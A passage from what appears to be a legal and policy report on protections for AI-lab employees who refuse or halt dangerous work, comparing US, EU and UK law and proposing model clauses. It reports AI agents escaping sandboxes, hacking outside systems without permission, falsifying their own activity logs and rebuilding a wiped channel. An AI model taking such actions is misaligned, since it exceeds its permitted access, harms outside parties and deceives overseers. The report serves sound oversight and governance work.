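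An employee has to show much less to be protected for reporting the same problem. Section 1102.5(b) protects an employee who gives information to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" that it shows a breach of the law. In *Contreras v. Green Thumb*, excerpted in Plaintiff Magazine (2026), the court held that a worker who had misread the law could still be protected.

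But the belief must have some basis. The Ninth Circuit (2026) rejected a claim by Veto, a Boeing employee who had complained that a coworker smelled of marijuana. Veto had never seen anyone use or possess the drug at work, and 14 people who worked near the coworker had not indicated any suspicion. An engineer who fears that a model is unsafe can likewise expect to be asked what the test results showed and whether colleagues on the safety team shared her view.

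She should therefore write to her manager before she refuses, naming the promise she thinks the company is breaking. The company might be free to punish her for refusing, but not for sending the message. If she shows that the message contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. It might prove this by showing that it fires everyone who turns down an assigned training job.

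She might also sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy. Ben Gantt, writing on the labour law blog OnLabor, points out that an employee fired for disclosing a serious risk might have this claim. California courts have long allowed it for employees who refused to break the law. But the policy has to come from a law, so this claim is also weak when the danger is legal.

### Catastrophic risk under SB 53

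SB 53 has its own whistleblower section, which covers some dangers even when no law is broken. It protects employees who make reports but does not mention those who refuse work. Under the text on FindLaw, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's work creates a catastrophic risk and, as a result, a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The employee can tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with authority to deal with the problem.

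The definitions, also on FindLaw, make this a high bar. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
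- evade the control of its developer or user.

LawAI objects that the wording seems to treat a risk of 49 deaths as too small to report. The single-incident rule also excludes a model that might kill hundreds of people separately over several months. The worker does not have to prove that a catastrophe will happen, but the facts needed for a reasonable belief about the size of the harm may not exist yet. For example, someone who knows that a model can break into other companies' computers may have no idea whether the damage would reach $1 billion.

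The protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include physical harm from a model that has escaped control and some thefts of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The protections very likely cover the person who signs the safety report, but may not cover the engineer who starts the training job unless her duties include safety or security. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but LawAI notes that AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour.

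SB 53 uses a lower standard for its internal reporting channel. Large developers must let covered employees report these dangers anonymously if the employees believe in good faith that the danger exists. The company has to send the employee monthly updates and share the reports with its directors every quarter. But protection from retaliation still depends on reasonable cause. As LawAI points out, an employee with an honest but poorly supported fear can properly use the channel and still have no claim under this section if the company identifies her and fires her.

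The remedies are stronger than those of section 11(c). The employee can sue without waiting for an official, and a judge can grant temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the punishment would frighten other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. The civil penalty is at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI thinks will not deter companies with revenue above $500 million. Damages and a court order reinstating the employee should deter them more.

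### New York, Congress and the European Union

An engineer in New York would be better protected, because section 740 of the state's Labor Law already covers workers in every industry who object to, or refuse to take part in, an activity they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The state's new AI law, the RAISE Act, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it has no whistleblower section. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

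New York's law comes closest in the United States to giving workers a right to refuse dangerous AI work. It covers refusals as well as reports, the danger can be to strangers, and the worker can be reasonably mistaken. LawAI notes that it also covers contractors and has no 50-person threshold. An engineer who refused to work on a training run would still have to explain what the run was likely to do. Test results showing that the last model attacked outside computers, and that nobody had fixed the cause, might be specific enough, but a general warning that more capable models are dangerous probably would not be.

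The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, uses almost the same phrase but applies it only to reports. It would protect people who tell officials or their own company about what they reasonably believe is a breach of federal law, a security weakness, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) says the bill would probably not cover fears of highly speculative future harm or disclosures to the media. The bill would protect an engineer for telling her manager about the danger, but she could still lose her job for declining to start the run.

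In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. All of these were still proposals in August. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

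In the European Union, the AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. The directive protects reporting and, in some circumstances, going public, but it gives no general right to refuse work. The older safety directive behind Britain's section 100 covers steps to protect other people from serious and imminent danger, at least when the worker cannot reach a superior. An engineer refusing a manager's order would find that protection hard to use, because the manager is a superior the engineer can reach.

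### The same engineer in London

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London, where section 100(1)(e) of the Employment Rights Act 1996 might protect an employee who refuses to work on a model she believes is dangerous, because it also covers danger to the public. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the subsection could protect a chef who had refused to cook chicken he considered unfit to eat. The chicken, like a dangerous model, could have harmed people who didn't work for the employer.

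The main difficulty is showing that the danger is imminent. Customers would have eaten the chicken that day, while a model may take months to train and might do no harm until someone uses it. So an engineer who refused to start the run probably wouldn't be protected unless she reasonably feared harm during training. She would have a much stronger case if agents were already attacking a hospital's computers and her manager told her to keep them running. Refusing to sign the report would rarely count as a step against imminent danger, though it might if her signature were the last thing needed to release the model that afternoon.

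British law also protects employees who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, if they reasonably believe both that this is true and that reporting it is in the public interest. The danger need not be imminent. As in California, an employee who refuses work should explain her reasons to the employer in writing, because the explanation may be protected even if the refusal is not.

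| Law or bill | Refusals or reports? | What the worker needs | Would it protect the engineer's refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US safety regulation | Refusals | Reasonable fear of her own death or serious injury, and four other conditions | No |
| US group action, section 7 | Both | Action with colleagues over their own interests | Doubtful, and not if she is a supervisor |
| California section 1102.5(c) | Refusals | An activity that really would break the law | Yes, if she is right about the law |
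| California section 1102.5(b) | Reports | Reasonable cause to believe that there is a breach of the law | No |
| SB 53 | Reports | Reasonable cause to believe that there is a danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | No |
| New York section 740 | Both | Reasonable belief in a breach of the law or a substantial and specific public danger | Probably, if the danger is specific enough |
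| Proposed federal Act | Reports | Reasonable belief in a breach, security weakness or neglected danger | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Reports | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | No |
| Britain's section 100(1)(e) | Protective steps, including refusals | Reasonable belief in serious and imminent danger to anyone | Only if harm is close |

### What the developers promise

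The developers' policies promise employees ways to raise concerns. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, any employee can raise a concern about a possible breach. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 lets staff report possible breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy and promises to protect them from retaliation. It also rules out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

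Neither document gives an individual employee the power to refuse a task or halt a training run, whatever the employee believes. Senior leaders decide whether to continue. An engineer at one of these companies who has a doubt can report it and wait for an answer, while a contractor at a TotalEnergies site who has a doubt can stop the job.

The companies do sometimes stop work. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training in 2026 while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shelved the launch of a model that had failed its own safety tests. These company decisions do not show what would have happened to an engineer who had stopped the same work before the company did.

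### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the company's most serious incident of the summer, in which its agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

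The three say the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks and had examined OpenAI's records of the hack. He says the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get IT staff to remove her access afterwards.

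OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for speaking about safety. It said "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with the outside evaluators. In an internal memo the company shared with NPR, a research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in the three employees' letter, including continued work with outside researchers. The research leader also wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

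None of the three describes refusing a task, so a right to refuse would not have settled their dispute. Their protection under SB 53 would depend largely on whom they told about their concerns. It would not normally cover what they told METR, which is neither a government agency nor an OpenAI manager. Concerns they raised with their own managers could be protected if they had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If raising those concerns contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway over sensitive information. A vague oral explanation would not be enough. The allegation about the executive's inbox is more specific, and a court might accept it as an independent reason for dismissing Wang if the evidence supported it.

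The public accounts do not show who is right. But section 1102.5 does not protect employees from action over breaches of trade secrecy, and people who investigate AI incidents routinely handle secrets. An employer that wanted to remove a critic could probably find a rule they had broken, but it would also have to act on a real leak even if a critic was responsible.

Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar dispute from January 2026. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of misconduct, which she denies.

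### Resigning and protesting

Other employees have left, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years of research into training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were caught in a race to build superintelligence before less careful rivals. Hubinger and another Anthropic team leader, Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of his account while still working there. According to Nolan, executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, since more powerful models also tend to follow users' intentions better.

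David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in an essay in *The Atlantic* at the start of October. He wrote that the company had thrived by trial and error and was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to copy the backup systems and slow planning of nuclear power plants. Constantin reports that OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

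Employees can resign without meeting any belief test, but they give up their pay and their influence inside the company, and they may risk wealth they have already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on these agreements. Resigning also does not stop the work if the company can find someone else to do it.

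During a union drive over military contracts in spring 2026, Google DeepMind workers in London threatened "research strikes", in which they would withhold research work. Section 100 would probably not protect them, because it did not protect the electricians at Sandwich who stayed away to press a grievance. British law protects strikers separately, but only if there has been a ballot and the dispute is mainly about matters such as their own conditions or duties. Researchers who object to working on weapons could argue that the dispute is about their duties, but their case is weaker if they object only to Google's choice of customers.

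Some DeepMind staff have also petitioned managers to remove a contract term that forbids them to criticise Google, even after they leave. Google replied that it has always encouraged open discussion of safety and does not plan to enforce the term against former employees, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which cites the *Washington Post*. By early November, Google had begun leaving the term out of new contracts but had not changed the old ones. One anonymous employee thought an unenforceable term could only be there to intimidate people. It can have that effect, because a former researcher who wants to speak publicly has to rely on Google's stated plans or pay a lawyer to find out whether the term is valid.

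## Writing a belief standard for AI developers

In May 2026, Google DeepMind's London staff asked for an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds (Fortune, 2026). Someone who refused work on these grounds would not have to show that it was dangerous. In November, the staff's unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that handles disputes between unions and employers, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). The vote will cover about 1,200 people, and the organisers want to write the right to refuse into a collective agreement (Steinhorn, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026).

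Other proposals concern danger, and the most detailed is in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), written for a possible US government project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Under this proposal, a junior engineer who suspects an extreme and imminent risk could have a training run halted at once. A senior colleague on a rota would carry out the halt, and would keep away from the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the project's board would make the final decision.

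In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to protect objectors as Toyota protects its assembly workers, any of whom can pull a cord to stop the line. They would also put an independent supervisor inside each company, with the power to block very large training runs, releases of very capable models, and agents working outside a sandbox (a closed test environment). For now, they ask companies only to publish who holds such powers.

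At present, the people who can stop an AI release are senior. At OpenAI, for example, a four-person panel led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter can halt the release of a system it finds unsafe (Fortune, 2025). The law adds little to such company arrangements. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explained when a halted system could restart.

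These proposals give more detail about who could stop work than about what that person would have to believe. Workplace safety law is more detailed about the required belief, so its standard is worth checking for parts an AI developer could use.

### Which parts of the standard transfer

| Element | Does it transfer? | Version for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith | Yes | The same |
| Reasonable person | With changes | A competent researcher with the same evidence and the same time |
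| Seriousness | With changes | Death, serious injury, or an AI system breaking into other people's computers |
| Imminence | No | Harm could become impossible to prevent before an independent review |
| Danger to the worker | No | Danger to anyone |
| Asking the employer first | Yes | Ask, unless there is no time |
| A regulator to call | Not yet | An independent reviewer with a deadline |

#### Good faith

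Like a maintenance worker, an engineer must honestly hold the belief and refuse because of it. But her employer is likely to question her honesty on different grounds, because many AI engineers have said publicly that their industry may need to slow down. A company could dismiss any refusal by one of them as political, whereas nobody suspected Deemer and Cornwell of opposing their employer's business.

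That argument should carry little weight. Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Brown, the garbage truck driver, may also have had a second motive, but the court still accepted that he honestly feared the brakes were unsafe.

#### The reasonable researcher

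Most people can judge whether a pressure gauge in the red is alarming, but few can judge a network log. The standard should therefore compare an engineer's belief with what a competent researcher would have believed with the same access to evidence and the same time to think. An engineer who ignored an explanation available to her could not plead ignorance of it, and a company could not defend itself with test results it had kept from her.

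The test for a belief should be whether a competent researcher could hold it, even if most would not. Experts disagree too widely about AI for the test to depend on what most of them think. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* predicts that staff will hold a range of opinions and that organisational incentives will favour the less cautious ones. A majority test would reinforce that bias.

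The drawback is that almost any general view about AI counts as reasonable under this standard, because some competent researcher holds it. Requiring reasonableness therefore does little to limit the right to refuse work. The limit has to come from requiring a belief about something specific, such as a particular test or safeguard.

Asking about safeguards also helps with hazards that nobody can see. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. In May, an engineer probably could not have shown that the agents were going to attack Hugging Face, but she could have shown that they were using the internet without permission. That evidence would have protected her under a standard based on broken safeguards, but not under one that required her to foresee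 a catastrophe.

Some failures leave no such clue, and the agents in that incident also falsified their own activity logs. A belief standard does not help when nobody has any sign of a danger. Only tests and audits done whether or not anyone is worried can find it.

#### Seriousness, time and other people

"Death or serious injury" is too narrow for AI work because it would probably exclude the break-in at Hugging Face. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk is too high for someone who has an hour to decide. The version in the table covers death, serious injury and computer break-ins, with no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. It still excludes embarrassing answers and most bugs.

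Imminence is harder to apply to AI. A model may take four months to train and do no harm until its release, but once strangers have downloaded its weights, the company cannot get them back. The standard should therefore measure imminence by how soon someone will take the irreversible step, even if the harm comes a year later. If an independent person can review the step first, the engineer should ask for a review. This requirement is close to the American regulation's time condition. Under this test, an engineer will often have a weaker case for refusing to start a training run, which her colleagues can pause, than for refusing to publish the resulting model.

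A belief standard for AI developers needs no new wording to cover danger to the public, because Section 100(1)(e) in Britain and the US Energy Department's rule for contractors already cover people outside the workforce.

#### Asking first, and someone to call

An engineer can usually ask her employer to fix a problem more easily than a roofer can, because she can send a timestamped message in a minute. Unlike the Energy Department's rule, an AI rule should make an exception for people who have no time to ask. It should also set a deadline for the employer's answer, or a manager could block a refusal by ignoring the message.

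The regulator is the element of the standard that most clearly fails to carry over to AI. Most American workers can call OSHA instead of refusing, but an AI engineer has no comparable agency to call. Perez notes that Congress has created no system for stopping AI, and that state laws require reports, assessments and disclosures without giving anyone power to interrupt a running system. Californian and EU rules, which *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains for laboratory staff, do require developers to report certain incidents, but reporting an incident does not pause a run.

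The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Even if it became law, an engineer with a suspicious log would need an official who could look at it the same evening.

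If a developer with no regulator to turn to copied the American condition that official help would come too late, every refusal would satisfy it. An independent reviewer with a deadline could supply the missing limit. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the plan gives the evaluators no power to stop anything. They propose supervisors paid from a fund shared by the companies, so that no company could cut off the pay of someone who had ruled against it.

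### Two model clauses

The two clauses below are illustrations written for this report and do not come from any company's policy or any law. In both, "serious harm" has the meaning given in the table, and the reviewer is someone the company cannot dismiss.

> **Declining a task (illustration).** Anyone working for the company, including a contractor, may decline a task if they honestly believe that it would (a) expose anyone to serious harm that an independent review could come too late to prevent, or (b) require them to make a false statement about safety. The belief must rest on facts about the task or its safeguards, and must be one that a competent researcher with the same evidence and time could share. The person must first give the safety officer their reasons, unless there is no time. Once the reviewer has answered those reasons in writing, the person may keep declining only if the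 belief is still reasonable. The company must not punish an honest and reasonable mistake.

> **Halting a run (illustration).** Anyone working on a training run, a test or a deployed agent may have it safely stopped, or prevent it from starting, if something specific they observed makes them honestly suspect that a safeguard has failed and that serious harm to anyone could follow. They must report the observation within one hour. The company must ensure that the reviewer decides within four hours, and the halt lasts until then. The reviewer may extend it only on reasonable grounds to believe the danger exists. Nobody may call a second halt on the same facts. The company must not punish an honest mistake.

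An engineer needs a reasonable belief to decline a task, but only an honest suspicion based on something she has seen to halt a run. The threshold for a halt is lower because, as in company stop-work programmes, somebody else soon takes over the decision. Here that happens within four hours, whereas a refusal can last for weeks.

The longer a halt lasts, the more likely the feared accident must be to justify it. Suppose a halted run wastes $2 million a day in idle computers and the accident would cost $50 million. A four-hour halt costs about $333,000, so it is worthwhile if the chance of the accident is above roughly 1 in 150. A ten-day halt costs $20 million, so the chance would have to be above 40%. One odd line in a log might justify believing the chance is above 1 in 150, but it could hardly justify believing it is above 40%.

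The thresholds could reasonably be set the other way round, as they are at the SLAC laboratory, because halting a run may leave hundreds of colleagues idle, while declining a task inconveniences a manager. This argument would be stronger if halts lasted for days or if engineers could not resume a run from a saved copy. Halting a deployed agent can also do damage, for instance if it is halfway through repairing a hospital's database, so the clause requires a safe stop.

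#### Mistaken and strategic halts

Even short halts add up if too many people can call them. Suppose each person who can halt a run does so by mistake once every ten years, and each halt lasts four hours. If a company gave 2,000 employees this power, there would be 200 mistaken halts a year, which would stop a single large run for 800 hours, or 9% of the year. If only the 100 people working on the run could halt it, mistaken halts would stop it for 40 hours a year. The model clause therefore covers the people working on the run, who are also the most likely to notice a fault.

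An engineer who wanted to slow her company down could still look for a new anomaly every week. But she would need an honest suspicion each time, and a run of trivial halts would be good evidence that she had none. Inventing a log entry would not count as an honest mistake. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* considers a rule under which staff could only request a pause, which would be safer for the employer. It treats letting everyone pause work immediately as the most cautious policy, because nobody can rule out a danger that grows within hours or even minutes. To limit sabotage, it relies on senior approval of longer pauses.

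People may also fail to use a power they have. Perez describes a man who got caught at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button, although anyone was allowed to. He died ten days later. One unusual accident cannot show how engineers would behave, but a company that worries only about unnecessary halts overlooks the risk that employees won't stop work when they should.

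### Fourteen connections to an outside address

In the first invented case, 200 AI agents are taking a hacking test in a sandbox that should have no internet connection. At 6 p.m. an engineer looks at the logs and finds 14 connections to an address outside the company, three of which include attempts to log in. Her manager has told her to prepare the next run, which has 1,000 agents and starts at midnight.

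The halt clause covers her because she has seen something specific that suggests the isolation has failed, and the agents may be trying to enter somebody else's computers. If she halts both runs at 6:10, she has to report the logs by 7:10 and the reviewer has to decide by 10:10. If the address turns out to belong to a contractor that monitors the test, the midnight run can still start on time. Four hours of testing will have been lost to a false alarm, but she keeps her protection, like the worker with the broken pressure gauge.

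She may also decline to prepare the midnight run. A competent researcher could believe from those logs that the sandbox was leaking, and 1,000 agents might do a lot of damage before Monday. She has six hours, so she must give the safety officer her reasons before refusing. If she had found only one unexplained connection and no login attempts, she could probably still have called the halt, but she would have struggled to justify continuing to refuse after the reviewer offered an innocent explanation.

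Her belief is easier to defend now than it would have been a year ago. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and eventually found four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Those incidents are a tiny share of the records, but they make such a leak a known hazard.

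The halt also has to work. When OpenAI wiped the message board its agents had been using, they built another within days of the evaluations restarting. Perez had two language models classify about 1,200 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. In incidents involving agents where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly the technical means, not the legal authority. Halting the test does little if the agents have already copied a password and are working from another machine, so the reviewer should check for that before allowing a restart.

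#### Competitors who carry on

AI companies often object that stopping is pointless or even counterproductive if their competitors continue. Nolan explains that a company that slowed down alone could lose ground to less cautious rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing no matter what the others do, even if they would all prefer that everyone stopped.

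This is a serious argument against a six-month pause but a weak one against a four-hour halt. It is also irrelevant when the danger comes from the company's own sandbox. If 1,000 agents are about to attack a stranger's computers, a rival's progress does not make the attack any less harmful.

Companies have sometimes paused for longer without waiting for everyone else. OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Only days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic also paused some training and evaluations after finding that agents had taken unauthorised actions, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic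 Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026).

Developers would do better to act together on long pauses. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out four ways to do this, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, because competitors that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. The two model clauses avoid this problem because each company can adopt them alone.

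### A 12% chance of extinction

The second engineer thinks there is a 12% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. Her manager asks her to speed up a program that sorts customer complaints. She has looked for anything dangerous in the task and found nothing, but she declines it because she does not want to help the company build AI.

She cannot halt anything, because she has observed no failed safeguard. The refusal clause does not protect her either, because her belief does not rest on any fact about the complaints program. She does meet much of the clause, since she is honest, the harm could not be more serious, and her estimate of the risk is hard to call unreasonable when Anthropic's Hubinger also puts it above 10%.

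Rodgers lost for a similar reason. A danger that exists everywhere still counts, but only if the employee believes it is also present at work. By the same rule, an AI engineer can rely on the risk of extinction if she can connect it to her task.

Suppose her manager had asked her to switch off the monitoring of agents that design new models. She could argue that this would make a loss of control harder to notice, and that the agents might act before anyone reviewed the change. It would not matter that four rival companies were running the same risk. She would be refusing because of the loss of monitoring, and her 12% estimate would help explain why she took that so seriously.

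She might reply that even a tiny contribution to an enormous harm is serious. If 100,000 tasks contributed equally to a 12% chance of killing eight billion people, each would account for 9,600 expected deaths. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody knows how much a routine task contributes. The same reasoning would also justify refusing every task, so a right to decline a task would let her refuse all her work and keep her job.

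A dust that causes disease only after thousands of shifts poses the same difficulty, except that workers can measure dust. If the engineer is right about the 12%, the clause has a real weakness, because it leaves her unprotected against the largest danger. But she is objecting to the company's decision to build such models, and a rule about individual tasks is a poor way to challenge that decision. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes a more suitable method, in which technical teams would have to argue before each major stage that continuing was safe, and the board could approve continuing only by a supermajority.

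She could also act with others. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge to leave capability work for an agreed number of months, which would take effect only if enough researchers at every leading developer signed. Those who took part could lose their jobs, and those on American H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The right that DeepMind's staff want might suit her best, because she could rely on her conscience without having to find anything wrong with the complaints program.

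### Sixteen tests out of twenty

In the third case, a company's rules require 20 safety tests before it releases a model. The team has run 16. Three days before the release, a manager tells an evaluator to sign a report stating that the model has passed all 20, and says the other four are a formality.

Part (b) of the refusal clause protects her without requiring her to argue that the work is dangerous. She believes the statement is false, and anyone can check by counting. If another team had run the four tests without telling her, she would be mistaken but still protected, and the manager could end the dispute by showing her the results. Under California's law on refusing illegal work, she would be protected only if signing the report was actually illegal.

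The evaluator would have a harder time under part (a). Suppose the company's earlier models failed 5% of these tests. If failures are independent, the new model has about a 19% chance of failing at least one of the four. That is a good reason to run the tests, but it does not show that anybody is in danger. A missing test for help with biological weapons matters far more than one for bad language.

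Part (b) also has a narrow effect. If the manager changes the report to show 16 passes and four tests not run, the evaluator can no longer refuse to sign it on the ground that it is false. To object to the release itself, she must rely on part (a), and three days is enough time to ask the reviewer. The halt clause does not help her, because it covers runs, tests and deployed agents but not a planned release.

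#### Giving the task to someone else

The manager may not need her signature, because a colleague could sign the report in two minutes or an AI agent could complete it. Ontario requires an employer to tell the second worker about the first worker's refusal. That rule would help with the colleague, who might then count the tests too. It would help much less with an agent, which has no job to protect and may simply follow the instruction.

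This objection grows stronger as companies hand more work to AI. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing the large majority of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Nolan. An engineer who declines to write a piece of code may therefore delay it by only a few minutes. The writer behind the pledge to pause capability work concedes that the period in which researchers can have a major impact may be ending.

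A third sentence of protection could reduce the problem but not remove it. It would bar the company from giving a declined task to another person or to an AI agent until a named manager has read the reasons and recorded an answer to them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar record for every important decision. It would name anyone who overrode a warning but keep the names of the people who gave it from the public. Reviewers would later check whether the manager had dealt with the warning properly, even if the decision turned out well.

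The company could also require a human signature on safety reports. The evaluator's manager could still sign the false report himself, but his name would be on it, next to her written objection and a log showing 16 tests.
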